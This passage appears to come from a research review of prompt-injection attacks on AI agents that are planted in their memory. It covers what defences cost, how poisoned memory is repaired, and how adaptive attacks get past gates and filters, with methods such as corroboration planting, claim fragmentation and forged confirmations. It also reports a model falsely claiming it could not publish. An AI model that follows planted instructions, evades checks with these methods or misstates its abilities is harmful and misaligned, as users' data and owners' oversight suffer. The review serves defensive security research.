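Checks written in ordinary code take almost no time. TMA-NM's gate takes about 1.3 microseconds per decision, while a language model judging the same content takes about two seconds. In Bhowmik's test, the defence that judged retrieved memories increased the agent's use of tokens, the chunks of text that providers charge for, by 3.0%. All four defences together increased it by 4.5%.

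Defences that split the agent into several roles, or rerun parts of a task, cost more. Ma and colleagues measured this with Qwen3.7-Plus on the task with the planted mail rule. The table shows averages over 15 trials.

| Defence | Tokens (thousands) | Time (seconds) | Cost (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 170.7 | 78.1 | 1.85 |
| Watcher | 451.2 | 140.0 | 5.04 |
| ClawGuard | 396.6 | 117.7 | 3.68 |
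| MELON | 509.3 | 131.8 | 7.15 |
| PrivSep | 244.3 | 133.5 | 3.67 |
| ZoneClaw | 182.1 | 176.8 | 3.22 |

ZoneClaw used only 7% more tokens than the undefended agent, because each role loads just the files it needs. It still cost 74% more, probably because its four roles wrote more than twice as much text, and providers usually charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads. The extra 1.4 cents matters far less than the time a user spends answering even one question.

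The delay is more serious. ZoneClaw took more than twice as long as the undefended agent because its roles mostly run one after another. Ma and colleagues suggest running some of them in parallel and giving the simpler roles to smaller models, but they haven't tried either. The extra minute and a half would irritate someone waiting to send an email, though it hardly matters in a task scheduled to run overnight.

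## Removing planted text after it has been saved

When a gate refuses a payment, the note that led the agent to propose the payment stays unchanged in the workspace, and the agent may load it again in the next session. In an example from Xu and colleagues, GLM-5 had saved a planted note telling it to copy the user's social media posts to an outside address. When the user next asked it to publish some posts, GLM-5 sent nothing and wrongly claimed that it had no way to publish them. That stopped the attack, but MEMORY.md still contained the attacker's note, word for word.

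An attack can also subside by accident while the planted text is still saved. On Hermes, Qwen3-235B acted on 8 of its 12 planted memories in the first follow-up session but on only 3 in the second, because the agent had found its own earlier messages in the workspace and concluded that the job was already done. It left the planted memories unchanged, and four of them triggered in the fifth session. An owner who saw the harmful behaviour stop might wrongly conclude that the planted text was gone.

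### Permission to delete is not enough

Xu and colleagues tested whether agents would clean up their own files if they knew they were allowed to. They added a short text to AGENTS.md saying that the agent could review, edit and remove entries in MEMORY.md and HEARTBEAT.md. Over five follow-up rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B didn't delete or correct a single entry.

The permission text made Qwen less likely to save a planted scheduled task (21 of 30, compared with 28 of 30 without it). Once Qwen had saved a task, though, the text made no difference. In the first round, 17 of the 21 saved tasks triggered (81%), compared with 23 of 28 without the text (82%).

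This is a fairly weak test of whether models can clean their memory, because nobody asked them to look for problems. The added text even included an instruction that the files' contents "should be followed". Hermes has a periodic memory review, but it never removed anything in these tests either, perhaps partly because its trigger resets with every new session.

### Asking the agent to repair its memory

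*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests repair directly. In each of its 310 cases, the agent does an ordinary task that exposes it to planted text. If the agent saves the text, the researchers copy the poisoned memory and give the agent a repair prompt that doesn't identify the problem. A judge model then compares the memory before and after the repair attempt.

When asked to clean up, agents removed or neutralised the planted text in an average of 86.3% of poisoned cases. But they kept all the legitimate memories they should have kept in only 62.5% of cases, and did both in 56.1%. In about 30% of cases, they dealt with the planted text but lost at least one legitimate memory.

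The table shows how often agents did both, in percent, for each combination of harness, model and memory system. "Native" is the harness's own memory. Mem0-Graph adds links between entries that mention the same names or topics, and A-MEM stores linked, structured notes.

| Memory system | OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | OpenClaw, MiniMax-M3 | OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | Hermes, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Hermes, MiniMax-M3 | Hermes, GPT-5.5 |
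|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 46.3 | 70.2 | 87.5 | 37.1 | 47.3 | 51.2 |
| Mem0 | 35.1 | 65.2 | 86.0 | 31.8 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Mem0-Graph | 38.8 | 55.7 | 86.7 | 32.2 | 55.2 | 35.0 |
| A-MEM | 87.6 | 89.4 | 93.3 | 21.2 | 48.9 | 24.0 |

With A-MEM, GPT-5.5 repaired 93.3% of cases on OpenClaw and 24.0% on Hermes. A developer therefore can't infer much about repair from the model or the memory system alone.

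Losing one required memory counts as a failure, so the results don't show whether an agent lost a single preference or wiped the whole store. The researchers ran each case only once per combination, and the judge agreed with human annotators about 91% of the time, so small differences in the table are unreliable.

### Retracting a source

If the owner learns that a document was malicious, the harness can use the source record to retract the document and remove everything derived from it. This works even when the planted text looks harmless, because the harness doesn't have to recognise it.

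Motwani tested removal at the end of each simulated back-office run by retracting every document that had carried a planted item. Without source records, between 67% and 93% of the saved planted items remained, depending on the model. Newer entries had already overwritten the rest, so the retraction removed nothing. With source records, no planted items remained for any of the six models.

That second result follows largely from the design, because each label lists the documents behind an entry and merged entries keep the full list. Still, it shows that the lists survived 60 sessions of note-taking and merging. Munirathinam (2026) also found in *memorywire* that a source field was the most useful aid in recovering a poisoned memory store.

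Motwani didn't measure how many legitimate memories the retraction removed. Because the harness assigns labels per session, it is certain to remove some. If the agent read a malicious email and a genuine supplier's email in one session, the harness would delete the notes on both.

MemSecBench gives a reason to worry about this, but its figures don't apply to Motwani's harness, because its agents had to decide for themselves what to remove, while the harness follows a fixed rule. The harness's losses depend on how precisely it records sources, so finer records like MemLineage's should reduce them.

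### Revoking and replaying

Uyar, in *Selective Revocation and Replay*, describes a way to get the useful facts back. The harness stores every message, tool result, memory and summary as a separate object that never changes, with a list of the objects it came from. After someone flags a suspicious source, recovery has up to four steps:

1. The harness follows the links to find every memory and summary that descends from the source, including notes based on other notes.
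2. It revokes them, so that the agent no longer uses them.
3. It replays only the affected writes, leaving out the revoked material or substituting a clean version.
4. If it can't obtain clean inputs for a write, it rolls the whole memory back to an earlier checkpoint and replays everything that followed.

In one example, an agent reads a malicious reference file while working on travel expenses. It saves a note to consult a restricted file for reimbursement questions, and separately saves a useful fact about a reimbursement tier. After someone flags the malicious file, the harness revokes four objects and replays two writes. The agent then consults the public travel policy again and can still answer a later question that depends on the useful fact.

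The main test had eight chains of tasks, each with four sessions. The attack arrived in the first session, and the agent did ordinary work in the second. The third session tested whether the attack still worked, and the fourth tested whether the agent had kept a useful fact. Uyar ran each chain with two types of memory, one that stored separate entries and one that kept a running summary. The test used a deterministic program in place of the language model.

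The table gives the results for openly worded attacks. Attack success and facts kept were the same for both types of memory.

| Method | Attack success | Useful facts kept | Model calls, separate entries | Model calls, running summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 100% | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Delete the source | 0% | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Reset all memory | 0% | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Revoke without replay | 0% | 0% | 8 | 8 |
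| Full rollback | 0% | 75% | 17 | 17 |
| Revoke and replay | 0% | 75% | 9 | 17 |

The agent needed eight calls even with no recovery, presumably for the last two sessions. If so, replay added one call and rollback added nine, a larger relative difference than the one between their totals of 9 and 17.

"Revoke without replay", which is close to what Motwani's harness does when it retracts a source, lost every useful fact in the eight scripted chains. Those chains are not enough to predict how much a real agent would lose, but they show that deleting the right descendants can still leave the user with no useful facts if those facts came from the same writes as the planted ones.

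Replay saved nothing when the agent kept its memory as a running summary, because the harness fell back to full rollback every time. A summary mixes old and new material in one text, and each new version builds on the last. An agent that keeps its memory this way may have to redo all its work since the attack.

Uyar then tested the method with a real model, Qwen2.5 14B, on the two chains where it had looked strongest. Without recovery, the attack succeeded in all six runs. With revocation and replay, it failed in all six, and the agent kept the useful fact each time. These results are encouraging but limited, because the six runs repeat only two tasks and Uyar's live tests with running summaries were less stable.

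### What the repair depends on

Uyar also argues that the repaired memory is independent of the flagged sources under four assumptions:

- All influence between sessions passes through stored objects.
- The record of where those objects came from is complete.
- The flagged sources include every compromised one.
- Replaying a write with the same inputs gives the same output.

The second assumption is hard to meet because rewriting can easily break the link between a note and its source. If a link is missing, the harness won't find the note that depends on it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, similarly treats a rollback as covering only the descendants that someone has discovered. This kind of repair would miss a line in OpenClaw's MEMORY.md that has no separate source record.

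The third assumption is probably even harder to meet. In Uyar's test, the harness received the correct source, usually a single malicious file. In practice, the owner may only know that the agent sent a strange message last Tuesday. Flagging every email from that month would catch the source but would also revoke far more of the useful memories.

*MemAudit* (2026) ranks stored memories by how likely they are to have caused a known failure, then removes the highest-ranked ones. This made agents safer while preserving useful memory, but it worked less well when much of the memory was poisoned. It also needs a failure to start from, so it can't trace a planted note that hasn't yet caused one.

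### Revoked entries that the agent still reads

Uyar's harness marks entries as revoked and keeps them in its log. The mark only works if the software that fetches memories acts on it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested this on five memory systems by storing an outdated company policy alongside its replacement. They then asked agents to make decisions for which the two policies required different outcomes.

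Two systems marked the outdated policy as revoked but still returned it, ranked above the current one. The agents saw only the text of each policy, not the mark, and took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). Telling the agents to disregard outdated facts reduced this only to 37.2%, because they couldn't tell which policy was outdated. When the system filtered out revoked entries before the agent saw them, no agent took the unsafe action.

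One of the two systems, Mem0, applies this filter by default, but Shen and colleagues had switched it off. The failure is therefore easy to prevent, but a developer has to check that the filter is on. Mem0 was less reliable when it had to infer from ordinary text that a policy had changed. Mem0 and two of the other systems did not record the revocation in any of the nine scenarios.

Deleting planted text can leave copies of it behind. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a run in which a memory system generated 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. Deleting one of the original messages would leave any memory based on it in place. Mem0 also saved the text of deleted memories in a history table.

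A copy in a history table is mainly a privacy problem, because planted text can't steer an agent that never loads it. Copies in summaries are more dangerous. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an invented secret, deleted the original record, and then asked for the secret. Qwen2.5 7B still revealed it in about two thirds of cases, while matching agents that hadn't seen it never did. Models could often rebuild the secret from pieces stored separately, so no complete copy had to survive. Planted instructions could persist in summaries in the same way, but nobody has shown that they survive deletion as often.

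### Actions outside the workspace

Repairing memory doesn't undo a payment or an email the agent has already sent. Uyar excludes such effects, and the test agent could only search and read local files. Full rollback could do further damage with a more capable agent, because replaying everything since the checkpoint might send the same payment again.

*ACRFence* (2026) examined 12 agent frameworks and found none that guarantees a tool call will take effect exactly once. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews work in which restoring a checkpoint led to a double payment and to unauthorised mail forwarding. Restoring old state can also bring back permissions that the agent has already used. *ACRFence* cites a case in which single-use access tokens reappeared after a restore. The one-time approvals described earlier could presumably fail in the same way if the harness rolled back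 its record of accepted approvals.

A harness can make an agent less likely to repeat outside actions after a rollback by recording them in a separate log that the rollback doesn't erase. Some systems also record a compensating action for each change, such as cancelling a booking, and carry it out during recovery. This works only if a compensating action exists and the outside service accepts it, and none exists for a private file that the attacker has already read.

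Researchers have paid much less attention to recovery than to prevention. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, lists 452 safeguards, of which 14 correct a compromised state and two more deal with recovery. Tan and colleagues leave recovery to future work, so DASGuard has no tested procedure for recovering from an attack that it fails to detect before the text is saved.

In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) call rollback the rarest capability. They argue that an agent's outside actions should remain traceable to the stored text that authorised them. An owner who discovers a planted note could then at least find out which payments to dispute and which people to warn.

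## How the defences hold up against attackers who know them

Most of the success rates in the earlier sections come from attacks that did not change in response to the defence. But the papers describing these defences are public, often along with the code, so a real attacker can study a defence, write an attack for it, and revise the attack when it fails. Security researchers call this an adaptive attack.

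Published tests differ a lot in how much of this freedom they allow:

- Fixed attacks: the researchers run a set of texts and never change them in response to the defence.
- Attacks written for the defence: someone who knows the design writes attacks aimed at it, but doesn't revise them after seeing them fail.
- Optimised attacks: a person or a program tries an attack, looks at the result and revises it, many times over.
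- Independent red teams: people with no stake in the defence attack it by any method they like.

The table shows the most demanding published test of each system. The last two figures are averages over five models.

| System | Most demanding test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| DASGuard | Fixed attacks | 15.8% of steps |
| MemLineage | Fixed attacks | None in the main live test |
| PPMF | Written for it by its developers | 0 of 50 in the matching test |
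| ZoneClaw | Written for it by its developers | 0 of 30 |
| TMA-NM | Written for it by its developer | 0 of 1,344 |
| Progent | Optimised by another team | 3.6% |
| CaMeL | Optimised by another team | 0.6% |

Nobody seems to have published an optimised attack or an independent red-team exercise against any of the first five systems, the ones that protect stored text. Ouyang and Hou left the question of attackers who query MemLineage repeatedly for later work, and Louck ran laundering attacks only against a stand-in for it. Researchers have tested Progent and CaMeL against optimised attacks, but only within a single session.

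### Twelve defences that looked strong

The main reason to distrust tests that use fixed attacks comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden output from a model), adapting their attacks to each defence. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero, but the new attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

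For each defence, the researchers picked the attack method they thought most likely to work. In one method, a language model proposes changes to the most successful attack texts so far, and a program keeps the improvements. Another trains an attacking model by rewarding it for each success. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants.

Spotlighting is the most relevant of the twelve defences here. It puts markers around outside text and tells the model not to follow instructions between them. AgentDojo's fixed attacks got past defences of this kind as little as 1% of the time, but the optimised attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to ignore injected instructions, rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96% with the optimised ones. Of four detectors that scan text for injections, three let through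 more than 90% of attacks, and PIGuard let through 71%.

Spotlighting closely resembles the source labels that Motwani and Zhan and colleagues showed to models. Their results were good, but they tested only fixed attacks, so labels that nothing enforces could be just as fragile as Spotlighting. Newer models may resist attacks better. In *AutoDojo*, a kind of optimised attack that needs fewer resources succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1.8% of cases, both with and without Spotlighting.

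The detector results are a concern for DASGuard, because its gate acts only on text that its own detector has flagged. Once text is flagged, the defence relies mainly on source labels, but these can't help with text that the detector misses. No published study reports an attempt to exploit this weakness, so it is unknown whether attackers could do so in practice.

Nasr and colleagues allowed their attackers large computing budgets and, in the detector tests, fed the detector's confidence score back to the attacking program. Someone emailing a stranger's agent would not see that score. They wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken at all, and left open how difficult that would be.

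Detailed knowledge of the defence sometimes mattered less than one might expect. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defence. With full knowledge, it succeeded 95% of the time by finding texts that triggered no malicious action when MELON reran the agent without the user's request.

On a subset of the tests, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contest participants, taken together, succeeded 100% of the time. The failure of an automated attack is therefore fairly weak evidence that a defence is safe.

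### Why a gate outside the model is a different target

All twelve defences need a model to read the attacker's text and judge it correctly, so a patient attacker can keep rewording the text until the model makes a mistake. None of them was an enforcement gate like those in PPMF and CaMeL. PPMF's gate compares a trust level with a risk class and never reads the text, so rewording the attack makes no difference if both are correct.

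Narisetty and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Developers solved that problem by fixing the structure of the command before inserting the user's text, having had little success with trying to recognise malicious text. A language model has no equivalent way to keep instructions and data apart, which is the argument for putting the check outside the model.

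To get past such a gate, an attacker must either reach the goal through actions the gate already permits or corrupt what the gate relies on. Fei and colleagues' experiment with compacted conversations is an example of the second method. Progent applied its rules correctly, but to a summary that passed as the user's message.

Most systems that protect stored text also use a model or a guess before the final comparison. Examples are ZoneClaw's Gatekeeper, MemLineage's influence scores and PPMF's matching of values to memories. The argument for gates applies only to the final comparison, so these earlier steps are as exposed to attack as any other model or guess.

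Narisetty and colleagues propose that adaptive tests of gates include forged source labels, attempts to talk the user into approving an action, and leaks through channels that the labels don't track. Hardly any of the tests below cover all three.

### Optimised attacks on gates and filters

The best direct comparison of gates with filters comes from *AutoDojo*, which tests ten defences against a fairly modest attacker. The attacker doesn't know which defence is running and learns only how many times each attack text succeeded. In each of six rounds, the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro analyses the earlier attempts for likely reasons they failed and writes a new one. The same text has to work on agents handling different user requests.

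The table gives percentages averaged over five models, with 389 attack cases per model. DataFilter is a model that removes injected instructions from tool output. DRIFT plans the agent's steps in advance and uses a model to judge departures from the plan.

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Optimised attacks | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 | 22.8 | 73.4 |
| DataFilter | 6.0 | 16.1 | 71.2 |
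| PIGuard | 0 | 9.8 | 43.5 |
| DRIFT | 1.7 | 4.1 | 54.4 |
| Progent | 2.9 | 3.6 | 67.4 |
| CaMeL | 0.6 | 0.6 | 37.2 |

After optimisation, the attack success rate rose by about ten percentage points against both filters. DRIFT, which uses a model in its check, let through more than twice as many attacks as before. The success rate rose only slightly against Progent and stayed the same against CaMeL. This is roughly what one would expect if optimisation works mainly on the parts of a defence that process text.

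All of CaMeL's failures were in the travel tasks. These failures may have little to do with its tracking, since CaMeL isn't designed to stop attacks that only make the agent write something misleading, such as a dishonest recommendation.

The first row of the table shows that, with no defence, the optimised attacks did worse than the fixed ones. This is because the attacking program had to return a new text even when an old one worked better. Its texts were also subtler, and models follow subtle suggestions less often than blunt commands. A real attacker could use whichever text worked, so the figures for the gates are probably a little low. Another reason Progent's figure is probably low is that the program optimised its attacks against a cheaper rule-writing model than the one in the final test.

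The comparison is independent for Progent and CaMeL, but not for PIGuard and DRIFT, which two members of the AutoDojo team, Ning Zhang and Chaowei Xiao, also worked on. Any resulting bias should have favoured PIGuard and DRIFT, but they did worse than Progent and CaMeL under the optimised attacks.

CaMeL had a low attack success rate, but agents using it completed only about half as many tasks as they did without it. Progent did much better on task completion in AgentDojo, but not in AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. There, GPT-4o mini with Progent completed 6.7% of its tasks when nobody was attacking, and 12.7% of the optimised attacks succeeded. Rules that suit one set of tasks can evidently block most of the useful work in another while still letting some attacks through.

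### Tasks that leave the choice of action to a file

Attacks in *AutoDojo* worked best when the user let outside content determine the agent's actions, for example by asking it to do everything on a to-do list. With GPT-4o mini protected by PIGuard, 54.2% of optimised attacks on such tasks succeeded, compared with 17.3% when the user specified the whole task. An attacker can add an item to the list that looks like ordinary data, so an injection detector has nothing to flag.

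The gates stopped most attacks on open-ended tasks, because they tended to permit only read-only tools for these tasks. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, however, 5 of 24 such attacks got past Progent. The true rate is very uncertain with so few cases.

Deciding which actions a gate should permit is hard when an agent runs scheduled tasks. In OpenClaw's heartbeat, the choice of action depends entirely on a file. A gate that permitted only reading would make the heartbeat nearly useless, but permitting every action specified in the file would offer little protection. The AutoDojo tests used no stored files, so they don't show how Progent or CaMeL would handle this case.

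### One adaptive template against Progent

Progent uses a model to write its list of permitted tool calls and to update the list as the agent reads new material. That model is the obvious weak point. In tests by Progent's own developers, attacks on it succeeded about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time.

Narisetty and colleagues repeated the exercise on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They wrote one attack template that presents the harmful action as routine and already approved, to try to get the rule-writing model to add that action to the list. The table gives the average attack success rate over three runs, in percent.

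| Tasks | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Slack | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Workspace | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

The drop from 25.8% to 4.2% is good evidence that Progent stops standard attacks on this model. The 2.6% is much weaker evidence that it stops adaptive attacks, because the adaptive attack may have been a poor one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its milder wording made the agent less likely to obey. Running the same text on an undefended agent would have tested this, but the experiment did not include that condition.

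The averages are also lower than they would be for an agent that follows injected instructions more often. On the workspace tasks, this model followed none of them even without a defence, so a third of the comparison could not measure Progent's effect.

With Progent, the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks under the standard attack, down from 45.2% without it, and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

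Narisetty and colleagues name two stronger attacks that they have not yet run. The first is a white-box attack, which uses the model's internal weights to compute an attack text. It may not be much worse than the attacks already run against Progent. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, adapted a white-box method and a black-box search to AgentDojo, and *AutoDojo* reports that the black-box search did better. Nasr and colleagues also found white-box methods unreliable against language models. The second attack, which Narisetty and colleagues plan to study next, would reach the attacker's goal using only actions that Progent permits. It seems the bigger concern, because a gate lets through any action that its rules allow.

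### Known gaps in CaMeL's tracking

CaMeL's developers have published weaknesses in their own system. According to Narisetty and colleagues, these include two working leaks, one through indirect dependence and one through error messages that an attacker can trigger. The developers also discuss a timing leak, which their implementation reduces.

CaMeL's tags follow values as the program copies and combines them, but information can also escape through what the program does. For example, an agent might visit a web page only if a private document mentions a merger. Whoever runs the website can then learn about the merger from the visit, although no tagged text has left the machine. An error can also leak information if private data determines where the program stops.

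Computer scientists have known about this problem since the 1970s, and it is hard to remove completely. If the harness tagged everything that depended on a private value, even indirectly, it would soon block much of the agent's ordinary work. Tracking all these dependencies would also make the gate larger and therefore harder to check for mistakes.

The demonstrated leaks reveal private information but don't plant instructions. A similar gap could still matter for stored text, because a web page can influence which memory an agent writes without any of the page's words appearing in that memory.

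Some tasks remain a problem even with perfect tracking, because untrusted text has to determine the action. For example, a user might ask the agent to read an email and add any proposed meeting to the calendar. CaMeL asks the user in such cases, but an attacker can then try to manipulate the user instead. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem for defences of this type.

### Attacks that the developers wrote themselves

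Ma and colleagues tested ZoneClaw against two attack strategies written with knowledge of its design. In corroboration planting, the attacker also supplies the approval that the Gatekeeper checks for before promoting a claim. In claim fragmentation, the attacker splits the harmful rule into claims that each look harmless on their own. They ran each strategy 15 times on the task with the extra email recipient.

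Corroboration planting succeeded in 11 of 15 trials against an undefended agent, and fragmentation succeeded in all 15. The original attack on this task had succeeded in 12 of 15, so the new attacks were about as effective or better. ZoneClaw stopped the new attacks in all 30 trials. The Observer saved the attacker's claims every time, but none of them reached the trusted zone, and the agent completed every task.

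This test is more convincing than the one on Progent because it has a strong result on the undefended agent. But Ma and colleagues ran it only with Claude Sonnet 4.6, on which ordinary attacks had also failed to beat ZoneClaw. An attacker would presumably start with Qwen3.7-Plus, the only model on which ordinary attacks had beaten it.

No one revised the two strategies after they failed, so how well the Gatekeeper would hold up over many rounds of revision is unknown. It can check a claim against files that the attacker can't edit, but it still has to read the claim.

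None of the 4,032 attack attempts in TMA-NM's largest test succeeded. A third were what Louck calls white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows how TMA-NM works. These white-box attacks used the forged confirmations described earlier.

These attacks are weaker than the ones that ignore the defence. The table shows success rates in percent, pooled over eight models. The lineage defence is Louck's stand-in for MemLineage.

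| Defence | Blatant attacks | Disguised attacks | White-box attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 27.6 | 22.2 |
| Language model as judge | 6.5 | 12.2 | 12.9 |
| Lineage | 24.4 | 9.3 | 0 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The forged confirmations got past the judge more often than the blatant attacks did, which makes sense because the judge reads the text. Without a defence, they worked only half as often as the blatant attacks. The lineage defence let through nearly a quarter of the blatant attacks but stopped every white-box one, so an attacker who knew about this defence and used the white-box version would have done worse than one who used the blatant version.

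The system judges a confirmation by the channel it arrives through, so forged confirmations were unlikely to fool it, and the test confirms that this part of the design works. The white-box attacks did not test a more worrying weakness. The same experiment matched text to find the memory behind an action, and a disguised value could evade the match.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues, who developed PPMF, also wrote their own adaptive cases, some with fake confirmations. These cases were just as unlikely to get past PPMF's gate. Their 50 attacks on the step that matches values to memories are probably the more informative test, since that step does depend on the attacker's text.

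### How much a zero proves

A result of zero successes is compatible with a range of true success rates, and the range depends on the number of attempts. A common way to calculate it is the Wilson 95% interval. For zero successes in n attempts, its upper limit is

upper limit = 3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84)

The table applies this to the tests above.

| Test | Successes | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| ZoneClaw, one strategy | 0 of 15 | 20% |
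| ZoneClaw, both strategies | 0 of 30 | 11% |
| PPMF, confusing matches | 0 of 50 | 7% |
| TMA-NM, white-box attacks | 0 of 1,344 | 0.3% |
| TMA-NM, all attacks | 0 of 4,032 | 0.1% |

Combining the results for ZoneClaw's two strategies slightly favours the defence, because an attacker would use whichever strategy worked better. The 20% limit for a single strategy is fairer.

TMA-NM's upper limit of 0.3% also needs adjusting, because only 22.2% of the white-box attacks succeeded on undefended agents. Roughly 300 of the 1,344 attempts would therefore have done harm without TMA-NM. Zero successes in 300 attempts gives an upper limit of slightly more than 1%. That is still low, but the attempts repeat the same scenarios on eight models, so they are not really independent.

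These limits allow only for chance variation among attacks of the kind already tested, and an adaptive attacker will look for a different kind. Thousands more forged confirmations would shrink TMA-NM's interval further but provide no evidence about disguised values. Thirty attempts by a skilled outsider, each building on the last, could well be more informative than 4,032 runs of fixed scenarios.

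Attackers can also try more than once. Narisetty and colleagues cite a test of Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, in which an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates were lower, so attacks on some targets consistently failed, but the attacker succeeded against more than half of the targets within a hundred attempts.

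An attacker who plants text by email can easily try many times, and one success may be enough because the text stays in the files. ZoneClaw's 30 trials can't rule out a true success rate of 11% per email, which would be far too high for an agent that reads messages from strangers every day.

### Attacks optimised for memory

Optimised attacks on agents with memory exist, but nobody has yet used them against these defences. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested five memory systems in November. The agent works through a series of tasks, each in a new session. The attacker's text appears only once, in a tool result during the first session, so it can affect later sessions only through memory.

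The attacker's text starts as an ordinary planted instruction. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then revises it using a description of the memory system and feedback from practice runs in a separate environment. The table shows how often the agent, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, did what the attacker wanted, as a percentage of first sessions and of all later tasks.

| Memory system | First session, original | First session, optimised | Later tasks, original | Later tasks, optimised |
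|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 25.3 | 19.4 | 21.0 | 44.0 |
| Graphiti | 23.1 | 4.3 | 7.8 | 9.3 |
| Letta | 24.2 | 25.8 | 15.3 | 46.3 |
| Mem0 | 21.0 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 21.0 |
| Memora | 23.1 | 24.7 | 20.4 | 29.8 |

Optimising the attacks raised their success on later tasks with all five systems. With three of the systems, it also lowered success in the first session, by a factor of five for Graphiti. A benchmark like AgentDojo, which covers only the session where the agent reads the attacker's text, would have scored those optimised attacks as failures.

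Optimising the text helped the attacker in different ways on the two systems. Mem0 saved the optimised text in 77.4% of runs, compared with 60.8% for the original. Letta had already saved nearly all of the original texts, and the main change was that the agent acted on the attacker's text more often when Letta retrieved it, in 64.1% of cases, up from 23.6%.

That result counts against any defence that relies on the model's caution about what it remembers. ZoneClaw's Executor refused many harmful actions when the Gatekeeper had a weaker check, and several models in Motwani's test declined to act on labelled entries. However, nobody had optimised the texts in either test to overcome such caution.

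The optimised text also spread further. With Letta, the share of retrievals that included a later copy or rewrite of the text rose from 23% to 54%. Each rewrite can drop the source label, and it adds another entry that the harness has to find if the owner wants the text removed.

A fuller memory made the attack much less effective. When Yang and colleagues first loaded about 50 ordinary conversations, the agent followed the attacker on at most 5.3% of later tasks, and on none with Letta. People who have used an agent for months may therefore be at less risk. But each run had many later tasks, and with Memora the attack still succeeded at least once in 45.2% of runs.

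Yang and colleagues tested no defences and left that to future work. General tools could make such tests easier to run. *AutoPI* (2026) automates adaptive attacks through a small adapter that places an attack text, runs the agent once, and returns the result and a transcript. For a defence like PPMF or ZoneClaw, that run would have to include both the session in which the agent saves the text and the later one in which it might act on it.
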